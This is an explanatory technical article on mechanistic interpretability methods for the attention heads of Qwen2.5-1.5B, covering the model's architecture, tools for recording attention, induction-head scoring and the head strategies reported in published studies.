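# Methods for analysing attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B

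## What is an attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and what can be recorded from it?

Qwen2.5-1.5B is a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Qwen team at Alibaba released it in 2024 as one of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters are publicly available, so a researcher with one ordinary graphics card can download and run the model, record its intermediate values, and change those values to see how the prediction changes.

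An attention head is a part of a transformer model that carries information from one token to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 of them. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one. The resulting table of weights is easy to print but also easy to over-interpret. Studies of the model report that heads of the same kind follow different rules. For example, when a word has occurred several times, followed by a different word each time, some heads put their weight on the latest occurrence, some on the first, and some on the one whose context resembles the current context. These studies are part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what procedure a trained model carries out by examining its internals.

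### The model and its numbers

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers for this model, each with 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads, which makes 336 query heads and 56 key-value heads in total. Each query head computes its own table of attention weights. Six query heads share each key-value head, which supplies the vectors to which their weights apply, so changing one key-value head affects all six. This design, called grouped-query attention, saves memory while the model generates text. In this report, "head" on its own means a query head, and "head 13-4" means head 4 of layer 13, with both counts starting at zero.

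The model's width is the length of the vector it keeps for each token. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.qwen2_5._model_builders*, part of a library for further training of open models, gives a width of 1,536 and cites the official model repository for its values. A configuration file on the hosting site Hugging Face that names Qwen2.5-1.5B as its source gives the same figure. Twelve heads split this width equally, so each head's vectors have 1,536 / 12 = 128 numbers. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the same width and head size for the predecessor, whose architecture Qwen2.5 keeps.

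The model's dimensions match the totals on Qwen's model card, which lists 1.54 billion parameters, 1.31 billion of them outside the embeddings. With a width of 1,536, heads of size 128 and feed-forward layers of 8,960 units, each layer has 46.8 million parameters (only 5.5 million of them in attention), so the 28 layers have 1.31 billion. The embedding matrix, with 151,936 rows of 1,536 numbers, adds 0.23 billion. The embeddings are "tied", meaning that the same matrix turns each input token into a vector and turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

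Several models share these dimensions, and a result about a head in one may not hold for the head with the same number in another. The base version was trained only to predict the next token, on 18 trillion tokens. The Instruct version was trained further on more than a million examples of instructions with good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In PyTorch's code the two differ only in the maximum text length, which is 131,072 tokens for the base version and 32,768 for Instruct. The Qwen Team trained both on texts of at most 32,768 tokens before instruction training, so the base version's limit is a setting that exceeds the length of any text it was trained on. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Math version was trained from the Qwen2.5 base model on over a trillion more tokens of mathematical text, in pieces of 4,096 tokens.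 The Math version also has an Instruct variant.

### One token through one head

For the token at each position $t$, the model holds a vector of 1,536 numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each attention head and each feed-forward layer then adds its result, and nothing else changes the vector. A later head can use an earlier head's result only through this sum.

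Write $x_t$ for the residual stream at token $t$. The layer first rescales it, dividing by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying by a learned vector $g$ (a step known as RMSNorm):

$$\hat{x}_t = g \odot \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{1536}\sum_i x_{t,i}^2 + 10^{-6}}}$$

Three matrices then turn rescaled vectors into the head's working material, each with a learned bias added:

$$q_t = W_Q\,\hat{x}_t + b_Q, \qquad k_j = W_K\,\hat{x}_j + b_K, \qquad v_j = W_V\,\hat{x}_j + b_V$$

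The query $q_t$ belongs to the token at position $t$. The keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ belong to the tokens it can attend to, which are itself and all earlier tokens. Each vector has 128 numbers. Each head has its own $W_Q$ and $b_Q$, but the key and value matrices and their biases belong to a key-value head shared by six heads. In each layer, heads 0 to 5 use the first key-value head, and heads 6 to 11 use the second.

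Nothing in these formulas yet depends directly on where a token stands in the text. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) supplies that. It splits the 128 numbers of a query or key into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point through an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $i$, counted from 0 to 63, turns by

$$t \cdot 1{,}000{,}000^{-i/64} \ \text{radians}$$

at position $t$. The fastest pair goes round once in about six tokens, the slowest once in about five million. When a turned query meets a turned key in a dot product, the two positions reduce to their difference. A score therefore depends on the contents of the two vectors and on the distance between the tokens, and shifting both tokens along by ten places leaves it the same. Some models turn only part of each vector. *Keyless Attention* describes a case of each kind: *Keyless Attention* (2026) uses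 Pythia 410M, which turns a quarter of the coordinates, and Qwen2 1.5B, which turns them all.

The number 1,000,000 is called the base, and it is one of the settings that differ in the Math version. The Qwen Team raised it from 10,000 in the last phase of pre-training, when they lengthened the training texts from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. A configuration for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on Hugging Face has a base of 10,000, at which the slowest pair completes one rotation in about 54,000 tokens. Featherless' *Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B RoPE 300k* describes a variant with a base of 300,000 and the same trained weights. Changing this one line in a settings file can alter the scores of every head, so a record of attention weights should include the configuration that produced them.

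With $R_t$ for the rotation at position $t$, the score that the head gives token $j$ when reading from token $t$ is

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{(R_t q_t)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{128}}$$

and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{m \le t} e^{s_{t,m}}}$$

The sum stops at $t$ because a token cannot attend to later tokens. The head's attention pattern is the table of all $A_{t,j}$, with one row for each reading token. Each row must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful. In that case, a large share of the attention often goes to the first token of the text, which is called an "attention sink".

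What the head gathers is the weighted sum of the values,

$$z_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

a vector of 128 numbers called the head output. The layer's output matrix has 1,536 columns, and each head owns a slice of 128 of them, $W_O^h$. The slice converts the head output back to the full width, and the layer adds the results of all twelve heads to the residual stream:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_{h=0}^{11} W_O^h\, z_t^h$$

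Because this last step is a plain sum, a researcher can isolate any one head's contribution at a token. The contribution's effect on later layers is harder to isolate.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose the text is "tick tock tick", and shrink the head so that its vectors have two numbers and the residual stream has three. At the third token the query, already turned, is (2, 1). The turned keys of the three tokens are (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 0). The dot products are 1, 5 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives scores of 0.71, 3.54 and 1.41, whose exponentials are 2.03, 34.3 and 4.11, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. If the query at the second token is (−1, 1), the same steps give 0.80 and 0.20 there. The first token has only itself to attend to. The complete pattern is:

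| Reading token | tick (first) | tock | tick (second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tick (first) | 1.00 | | |
| tock | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| tick (second) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

If the values are (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 0), the head output at the third token is 0.05 × (1, 0) + 0.85 × (0, 3) + 0.10 × (2, 0), which is (0.25, 2.54) with unrounded weights. An output slice with rows (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (1, 1) converts this to (0.25, 1.27, 2.80). If the residual stream was (1.00, 0.20, −0.50) when the token entered the layer, adding this vector gives (1.25, 1.47, 2.30).

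### Where a head looks and what it passes on

Queries and keys determine which positions get large attention weights, while values and the output slice determine what the head passes on from them. Interpretability researchers call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit, after the letters of the matrices.

An attention pattern is direct evidence about only the first half of the head's computation, which determines where the head attends. In the example, setting the value at "tock" to (0, 0) and changing nothing else leaves the pattern exactly the same, with 85 per cent of the weight on "tock", but the head now adds (0.25, 0, 0.25) to the residual stream, and none of that comes from "tock". Two heads with quite different patterns will also add similar vectors if the tokens they attend to have similar values and the heads' output slices are alike.

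The biases on queries, keys and values make a difference to both halves. Multiply out the dot product in the score, with $R$ for the rotation by the distance between the tokens, and four terms appear:

$$(W_Q\hat{x}_t)^\top R\,(W_K\hat{x}_j) \;+\; (W_Q\hat{x}_t)^\top R\,b_K \;+\; b_Q^\top R\,(W_K\hat{x}_j) \;+\; b_Q^\top R\,b_K$$

Only the first compares the content of the two tokens. The last depends only on the distance between them, so a head can favour nearby tokens, or tokens at a particular distance, whatever the text is about. This matters for any claim that a head picks "the latest case" of something, because a general tendency to favour recent tokens would produce the same weights on many texts.

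The value bias $b_V$ has a simpler effect, which is to add the same constant vector to a head's output whatever the text. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the weighted sum of the values contains $b_V$ exactly once. The six heads in a group share this vector.

### What can be recorded, and with which tools

Every quantity in the formulas above is an array of numbers that a program can save during a run. They differ a good deal in size. For a text of 1,000 tokens, at two bytes a number, the whole model produces:

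| Quantity | Numbers per token | Storage for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering each layer | 28 × 1,536 | 86 MB |
| Queries | 28 × 12 × 128 | 86 MB |
| Keys | 28 × 2 × 128 | 14 MB |
| Values | 28 × 2 × 128 | 14 MB |
| Scores before the softmax | 336 × 1,000 | 672 MB |
| Attention patterns | 336 × 1,000 | 672 MB |
| Head outputs | 28 × 12 × 128 | 86 MB |
| Each head's addition to the residual stream | 336 × 1,536 | 1,032 MB |

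Storing the attention patterns for a 1,000-token text takes 336 heads × 1,000 reading tokens × 1,000 tokens read × 2 bytes, or 672 MB. The weights file in Qwen's official repository is 3.09 GB. Because patterns grow with the square of the text's length, they take up more space than that file at a little over 2,100 tokens, and would need about 720 GB at the full 32,768. Almost half of each table consists of zeros above the diagonal, and leaving those out saves nearly half the space but doesn't change the growth. Choosing beforehand which rows to keep saves more, since the attention weights from one reading token in the 1,000-token text take only 672 kilobytes for all 336 heads. It is also possible to store the queries and keys, about 100 MB together, and compute patterns from them when needed. Vectors taken straight from the query and key matrices have not yet been rotated, so the rotation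 has to be applied before computing a pattern.

Storing each number in two bytes also limits precision. The Qwen Team publishes the original models in bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. Rows of attention weights saved in that format may not sum to exactly 1, and a difference between two heads in the third digit of a weight may be due to rounding.

The most common way to get a head's attention pattern is with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running open models. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, setting `output_attentions=True` returns one array of post-softmax attention weights per layer, with dimensions for the text, the head, the reading token and the token read. It does not return the scores before the softmax. The head dimension is 12, even though the model's 12 query heads share 2 sets of keys and values.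 *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026), a study of attention sinks in small models that includes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, notes that the library expands the keys and values before it computes attention, so the arrays hold one pattern for each query head.

The setting does not work with every way of computing attention. A pattern over 1,000 tokens has a million entries, and moving them to and from the graphics card's main memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Fast attention programs avoid these transfers. According to Hugging Face, FlashAttention-2 splits the computation into small blocks and uses fast on-chip memory. It keeps running totals for the softmax across blocks and writes out only the finished head outputs, so it never has a complete pattern to return. "Eager" attention, which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as a simple matrix multiplication, builds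 the whole pattern and can return it.

SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention function, can call the fast programs. According to the documentation in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, SDPA does not support `output_attentions=True`, the setting that requests attention patterns, and the model falls back to the slower eager version with a warning. However, a user of a speech-generation package reported on GitHub that the same request stopped the program with an error. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` avoids this problem. Queries, keys, values and head outputs can still be recorded with the fast programs, because they are inputs to or outputs of the attention step.

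Most researchers record these other quantities with a library made for the purpose. One such library is TransformerLens, created by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. It attaches named "hooks" to points inside a model, which are small functions that can read or replace the numbers passing through. Its *Releases* page records that support for Qwen2.5 was added. Calling `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns every hooked quantity by name. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* recommends filtering by name to save memory, and it uses the name `hook_z` for head outputs. Patterns are named `hook_pattern`, and scores before the softmax are named `hook_attn_scores`.

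Studies that used TransformerLens may not be directly comparable if they loaded the model differently. Version 3 uses TransformerBridge, which by default keeps the weights as Hugging Face distributes them. The older loader, now deprecated, by default merged the normalisation step's learned vector into neighbouring matrices and centred some weights. These changes are meant to preserve the model's predictions, but values recorded inside the model may differ between the two loaders. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives queries, keys and values the same shape, with one vector per head, and does not discuss grouped-query attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the key matrix produces 2 vectors per token, not 12, so the size of the recorded array shows whether the library has already copied them for each head. The same page uses the name `attn.hook_out` both for what the attention step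 adds to the residual stream and for the residual stream after the addition, which are different vectors.

A third tool, nnsight, works on the Hugging Face model with its original module names and lets the user read or overwrite any module's input and output during a run, using ordinary Python code. The input to a layer's output matrix contains the head outputs in order, with the first 128 numbers belonging to head 0, the next 128 to head 1, and so on. Recording attention patterns still requires eager attention.

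### Induction heads and strategies

In "tick tock tick", the example head put most of its attention weight on "tock" when the current token was the second "tick". "Tock" is a successor token, meaning it came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. An induction head attends from a token to the successors of that token's earlier occurrences. If the head also passes on the successor's identity, the model can use this to predict "tock" again. This is how induction heads help a model continue a repeated phrase that wasn't in its training data.

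The definition concerns two neighbouring tokens, which a single head cannot connect on its own. The query at the second "tick" can match the key at "tock" only if the residual stream at "tock" already contains some trace of the token before it. In the usual account, a head in an earlier layer attends one token back and writes that trace. An induction head's behaviour therefore depends on what earlier layers write as well as on its own matrices.

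With one earlier occurrence there is one successor, and all induction heads have the same target. Several occurrences give them room to differ. Consider this text:

> In the town the bank opened. By the river the bank flooded. On the hill the bank closed. By the river the bank

From the last "bank", a head could attend to any of the three words that followed "bank" earlier. A head that attends to the first of these would attend to "opened", one that attends to the most recent would attend to "closed", and one that attends to the word from the matching context would attend to "flooded". At least three earlier occurrences are needed to tell these rules apart. Without the third sentence, "flooded" would be both the most recent of these words and the one from the matching context.

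An attention head's strategy is a stable rule of this kind that describes which of several candidate tokens the head attends to, and under what conditions. Attributing a strategy to a head means predicting how it will behave on text that hasn't yet been run through the model. If the head favours the latest successor, then swapping the first and third sentences above should move its weight from "closed" to "opened". If the weight stays on "closed", the head was responding to the word or to something else about that sentence, and the rule is wrong even if it fitted the original text well. A claim that a rule holds most of the time needs a rate and a description of the texts used to measure it.

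The word does not imply that a head has intentions or weighs options. It also does not imply that the head itself compares contexts. Even when a head's weights follow the matching context, an earlier layer may have made the comparison and written the result to the residual stream, where this head's query and key matrices read it. The rule covers only attention weights, so a head could favour the latest successor in every text tested and still add almost nothing to the prediction.

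## How are induction heads picked out from the model's 336 heads?

Researchers usually run the model on a text where an induction head has one predictable target, then score each of the 336 heads by how much attention it puts there. This is faster than inspecting every attention pattern by eye and leaves less room for disagreement. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) introduced the test in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* because they wanted a definition that would also work for models too large to analyse matrix by matrix.

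### The induction score

Take a block of $T$ different random tokens and repeat it once. Every token in the second copy has one earlier occurrence, and the successor of that occurrence is $T-1$ places back. A head's induction score is its average attention weight on that successor:

$$I = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=T+1}^{2T-1} A_{i,\,i-(T-1)}$$

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) and *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) both give the score in this form. Fedorchenko and Alumäe put a start token before the first copy, which shifts every position by one but leaves the distance of $T-1$ unchanged. Their models use grouped-query attention, like Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they score each query head separately.

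Suppose the block is "lamp river seven blue", so $T$ is 4 and the text has eight tokens. The score uses the rows for tokens 5, 6 and 7, and each target is three places back (in bold):

| Reading token | lamp (1) | river (2) | seven (3) | blue (4) | lamp (5) | river (6) | seven (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (5) | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| river (6) | 0.15 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | |
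| seven (7) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The score is (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.50) / 3, or 0.60. The last token, the second "blue", also has a target. It is the second "lamp", because that token comes right after the first "blue". The formula above leaves this row out. If a researcher includes it and the head puts 0.40 of its attention on that target, the score drops to 0.55.

Random tokens remove other reasons for attending to the successor. In ordinary text, a head might attend from "New" to an earlier "York" because "York" often follows "New" in English, even if the two words had never appeared together in that text. Olsson and colleagues wanted to exclude heads like this, which attend to any earlier token that would fit well next. In a random sequence no token fits better than another, so a head can identify the successor only from the repetition.

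Researchers choose the random tokens in different ways. Olsson and colleagues leave out the most common and least common tokens, Fedorchenko and Alumäe sample uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and Bajaj and colleagues use only common tokens. Uniform sampling will include some tokens that rarely appeared in training, and the model may behave oddly on them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by shuffling the tokens of real documents.

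Using random tokens doesn't rule out heads that always attend a fixed distance back, which the query and key biases make possible. The target is always $T-1$ places back, so a head that attends 49 places back regardless of the text would get a perfect score on a block of 50 tokens. Repeating the test with several block lengths would expose such a head, as would measuring its attention at the same distance in text without repetition.

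### From scores to a list

Olsson and colleagues note that the scores form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) uses a fixed threshold of 0.3 to decide which heads to reset during training. Fedorchenko and Alumäe instead take the highest-scoring heads, ten in one experiment and 3 per cent of all heads in another (which would also be ten in Qwen2.5-1.5B). Taking the highest-scoring heads always selects some, even in a model with no induction heads. A threshold can avoid this, but it only makes sense if scores from different set-ups are on the same scale, and often they aren't.

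Another way is to compare each head's whole attention pattern with an ideal mask, a table of the same size with a 1 in every cell where a perfect induction head would put its weight and a 0 everywhere else. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used this method on random tokens repeated twice to pick out the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

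Multiplying the two tables cell by cell and averaging over the target cells gives the induction score. Other measures of similarity also depend on where the rest of the attention goes. Cosine similarity, for example, divides the sum of the products by the lengths of the two tables, treated as vectors. A row with 0.6 on the successor and 0.4 on the first token of the text has a cosine of 0.83 with the ideal row. If the 0.4 is spread evenly over forty tokens, the cosine is 0.99. Both rows have an induction score of 0.6, but the head that uses the first token as an attention sink ranks well below the other by cosine similarity.

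### Matching and copying

The induction score measures only prefix matching, one of the two properties that Olsson and colleagues required of an induction head. Prefix matching means attending to "the token which induction would suggest comes next", which is the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. They also describe it as attending to tokens "followed by" the current one, but read literally, that would mean the token before the earlier occurrence, so an implementation should follow the first description. The second property is copying, which means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

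They measured copying on 25 random tokens without repetition. They multiplied what the head adds to the residual stream by the output embedding matrix, which gives the head's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. They then subtracted the average effect, set negative values to zero, and computed how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token compared with all the tokens in the sample. The result is rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

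The QK circuit does the matching and the OV circuit does the copying, so a head can do one without the other. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the successor but make the model less likely to predict it. Most heads with high matching scores also had positive copying scores, but a list based on attention alone would include the exceptions.

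Venkatesh (2026) found a similar problem in a small model. *Architecture, Not Scale* ran a version of the matching test on three Qwen2.5 models and three Pythia models. In Pythia-160M, the best head scored 0.672, but the model predicted the repeated token worse than chance, and disabling up to 20 heads made no meaningful difference. Either that head doesn't copy what it attends to or other parts of the model outweigh it, and its attention weights can't show which.

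Some researchers have deliberately dropped the copying requirement. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high matching score is enough, citing an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2023), who removed heads in ascending order of copying score. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly all heads copy a little. This is a good reason not to use copying alone to find induction heads, but it doesn't show that every head with a high matching score copies. The suppressing heads in larger models are counterexamples.

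Some evidence also suggests that the copying half carries information of its own. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that produced them. Its method was worse at finding those examples when it used a measure based only on matching instead of one based on the complete head.

Requiring heads to pass both the matching and copying tests can leave very few. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass both thresholds. The paper tests matching on 30 random sequences. For copying, it uses direct logit attribution, the part of a token's score that a head adds without passing through later layers, and compares the attended token with 512 random tokens that don't occur in the sequence.

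The published lists for Qwen2.5-1.5B rest on matching, so they may include heads that would fail a copying test.

### The heads found in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Venkatesh built 200 random sequences, each with a prefix, a pair of tokens A and B, a suffix, and then A again. A head's score is its average attention weight from the last A to B. The best head in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.965, the highest of the six models, so on average nearly all of its attention from the last A went to B. Venkatesh doesn't name that head. The paper also uses "top head score" for the damage done by removing a head, but the 0.965 can't be a measure of damage, because Pythia-160M has a high score and almost no damage.

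Venkatesh's heatmap of all the heads has a bright cluster around layers 14 to 20. The model has 28 layers, numbered from zero, so the cluster begins at the midpoint. This is later than in the 24-layer and 40-layer models that Olsson and colleagues studied, where most induction heads were in the first half.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, started with head 4 in layer 15, which they already took to be an induction head. They computed how similar every other head's attention pattern was to this one's and found a cluster of similar heads in layer 15. From this cluster, they studied five heads that differ in which repetition of a phrase they attend to most.

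A template is quick to use, but it carries over the particular attention pattern of the head it came from. Heads can look similar to it because they share an attention sink. If two heads each put 0.7 of their attention on the first token and 0.3 on two different tokens, the cosine similarity of their rows is still 0.84. A template can also miss induction heads that distribute their attention over several successors differently from the template head. Both problems are smaller with an ideal mask, because it contains no sink and, with only two copies, there is just one successor to attend to.

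Saanum and Schulz also don't say whether they number layers and heads from zero. The later paper by Saanum and colleagues does, and one of the induction heads it examines is 14-3, which would be 15-4 if counted from one. Saanum and Schulz's 15-4 may therefore be the same head or a neighbouring one. Anyone repeating the work would need to score both 15-4 and 14-3 to cover either case.

Saanum and colleagues also name heads 19-3 and 2-3 as induction heads. Head 19-3 lies in Venkatesh's cluster, but head 2-3 is far outside it. Induction heads depend on an earlier layer, so layer 1 is the first where one could work in the usual way, and head 2-3 is only one layer above that. High scores are most common in layers 14 to 20, but induction heads can also occur outside that range.

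### Heads that match meaning instead of identical tokens

The standard test repeats a sequence of random tokens exactly. Olsson and colleagues suspected that some heads match tokens more loosely, attending to what followed a similar token, such as the same word in another language. A random sequence has hardly any meaning to match, so a head that specialises in meaning may get a low score.

Feucht and colleagues looked for such heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Their approach builds on the fact that many words consist of several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to begin, a head that copies one token at a time should help predict "w", while a head that copies whole words should already help predict "ax".

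Their experiment uses two versions of a prompt. The clean version has random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w". In the corrupted version, different random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers run the clean prompt and save one head's output at the last random token before the second "w". They insert it at the same place in the corrupted run and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises. The average increase over 1,024 names and terms is the head's concept copying score. For the token copying score, they replace the word with random tokens and measure the probability of the very next token.

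The two scores pick out largely different heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads and token induction heads. Concept heads are mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more often late. When a word is about to appear again, token heads attend to its first token and concept heads attend to its last, such as "window" and "ane" in "windowpane". In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlate with attention to the next token at 0.63, and concept copying scores correlate with attention to the end of the word at 0.44, so attention is a useful but imperfect guide to which heads copy.

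The researchers then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each type with their averages and gave the models lists of words to copy or translate. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms. Disabling the concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not nonsense copying. Copying English words still worked after either intervention, presumably because either type of head can do it. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased sentences it should have repeated word for word. The two types of head were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9b.

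The division isn't strict even in Llama-2-7b. One head ranks third for token copying and also attends a good deal to the ends of words. Some concept heads put up to 0.20 of their attention on the next token, so they would fall below a threshold of 0.3 on the standard test. None of the four models is a Qwen model, so it is an open question whether Qwen2.5-1.5B has concept heads, and where. A list of its induction heads made with random tokens is best read as a list of token induction heads.

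The test for induction heads uses identical tokens, but the heads it finds can also match tokens that are only similar. Fedorchenko and Alumäe fed speech into three language models through a small trained converter, whose output vectors only approximate those of real words. They then blocked attention to the speech in the ten heads that scored highest on random text. In Llama 3.2-3B, this raised the word error rate from about 3.5 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent, while blocking ten random heads from the same layers did not change it.

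### How the settings change the list

Block length matters because a head can attend to the target by chance in a short text. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens scores 0.17 on a block of four, 0.014 on a block of 50 and 0.0007 on a block of 1,000. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses simulation to estimate the attention weight above which chance is an unlikely explanation, at the 1 per cent level. The estimates are 0.72 for a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 and 0.16 for 16. By this standard, a threshold of 0.3 is too low for contexts of 4 or 8 tokens.

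Short blocks also lower the scores of heads that match more than one token. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads that compare several preceding tokens. At the first token of the second copy, the preceding token differs from the one in the first copy, so a head that needs two matching tokens can't find a match. Its best possible score is 2/3 on a block of four and 48/49 on a block of 50. In Venkatesh's sequences only token A recurs, so such a head could score close to zero. That design may leave out some of the heads that matter most for questions about context.

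The maximum possible score depends on the number of copies. Olsson and colleagues repeat a block of 25 tokens four times and average all the attention weights that go to the right tokens in earlier copies. A token in the fourth copy has three such targets, which must share a total weight of at most 1. Taken literally, this average can't exceed 0.5 even for a perfect induction head, while the maximum with two copies is 1. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore much stricter with four copies.

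Published scores can be hard to reconcile, even for one model. Using a block of 1,000 tokens, Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, with most heads scoring similarly. If these are averages over all heads, a threshold of 0.3 would count roughly half of the Llama model's heads as induction heads, whereas the stricter double test found seven. The Qwen2.5-7B result is also hard to reconcile with Venkatesh's heatmap of the same model, where few heads score highly. The two groups may be computing or averaging the score differently, and until someone has checked, a threshold from one study shouldn't be used in another.

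The ranking of heads by score is probably more stable than the scores. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tests SpiritLM, a model that handles both text and speech, on random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of the two. The high scores were distributed similarly across the heads for all three, but their size varied with the input, so a fixed threshold would have selected different numbers of heads.

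The number of sequences mainly affects heads near the threshold. Olsson and colleagues average over 10 sequences, Fedorchenko and Alumäe over 40, and Venkatesh over 200. Each of Venkatesh's sequences supplies one measurement, while each of Fedorchenko and Alumäe's repeats a block of 50 tokens and supplies 49, so their 40 sequences contain 1,960 measurements (though those from the same sequence aren't fully independent). If a head's weight on the successor has a standard deviation of 0.3 across measurements, 200 independent measurements estimate its average to within about 0.04 at 95 per cent confidence. That is precise enough to classify a head at 0.965, but a head at 0.31 could fall on either side of a 0.3 threshold when the test is rerun with new random tokens.

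## What strategies do the attention patterns suggest?

In the standard test for induction heads, each token has only one earlier occurrence, so the test can't show how a head divides its attention among several. Saanum and Schulz examined this in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their attention maps suggest that induction heads in the same layer favour different positions, such as the first or latest occurrence, and that some heads' attention weights also depend on the preceding words.

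### One phrase, seven times

Saanum and Schulz repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and inspected the patterns of the layer's induction heads. By the seventh repetition, each token has six earlier occurrences and therefore six successor tokens. Four heads distributed their attention over them differently:

| Head in layer 15 | Where its attention goes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the previous repetition |
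| 4 | All earlier repetitions, about equally |
| 6 | Mostly the first repetition |
| 7 | All earlier repetitions, including the tokens around each successor |

The phrase never changes, so all six successors of a word are the same word. Heads 1 and 6 may therefore pass on much the same information even though they attend to different places, and the difference may hardly affect the prediction. The maps suggest that each head favours a position, which doesn't require comparing contexts. Query and key biases that favour short distances would be enough to explain head 1. If the numbering starts at zero, heads 1 and 4 use the same keys, so the difference between them must come from their queries. Head 6 is harder to explain by distance, because the first repetition gets further away as the text goes on. Earlier layers may mark words that have occurred before, which would leave only the first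 copy unmarked.

In a second test, Saanum and Schulz shuffled the tokens of the third repetition and left the other six intact. Heads 4 and 7 then put almost no weight on the third repetition. This result is more informative because every token of the phrase still occurs in the shuffled copy and still has a successor. When reading from the seventh repetition, a head that matched only the current token would give that successor a sixth of the total weight, the same as each successor in the five earlier intact copies. Heads 4 and 7 must therefore depend on something besides the current token. Matching two tokens in a row would be enough to explain this, since the token before the current one is the same in every intact copy and usually different in the shuffled one.

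Heads 1 and 6 are hard to compare with them on this text. From the seventh repetition, they attend mostly to the sixth and the first, so they would put little weight on the third whether or not it was shuffled. Head 1 could be checked on the rows of the fourth repetition, when the shuffled copy is the most recent one, but Saanum and Schulz don't report those rows separately.

The third test used three shuffled versions of the phrase, A, B and C, each appearing three times in a random order, such as A, B, A, C, B, C, A, B, C. The same word has different successors in different versions, so a head has to use context to find the right one. Most of the heads favoured successors from the matching version. The published example is head 7, which spread its attention over all earlier copies during the first three chunks and then attended mostly to the matching ones.

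All three results come from a single phrase, which the model may well have seen in training. Saanum and Schulz mention five induction heads but show four, and they describe the patterns without giving rates. They don't ablate any head, so the maps can't show whether these preferences affect the model's predictions. As with head 15-4, it is unclear whether they count these heads and their layer from zero.

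### Turning a pattern into numbers

A few simple measures can replace descriptions such as "mostly the last". For a reading token $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of candidate successors, one for each earlier occurrence of the token. The head's total attention to them is

$$M_t = \sum_{j \in S_t} A_{t,j}$$

and the share that goes to candidate $j$ is $p_j = A_{t,j} / M_t$. Dividing by $M_t$ removes the attention that goes elsewhere, for example to an attention sink. The entropy of the shares,

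$$H_t = -\sum_{j \in S_t} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

measures how widely the head spreads its successor attention. It is 0 if one candidate gets everything and $\log_2 n$ if $n$ candidates get equal shares. The number $2^{H_t}$ is easier to interpret, because it gives the number of equally weighted candidates that would have the same entropy. The matching share $C_t$ is the sum of $p_j$ over candidates from the matching context. If $m$ of the $n$ candidates match, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a matching share of $m/n$, which is the chance level.

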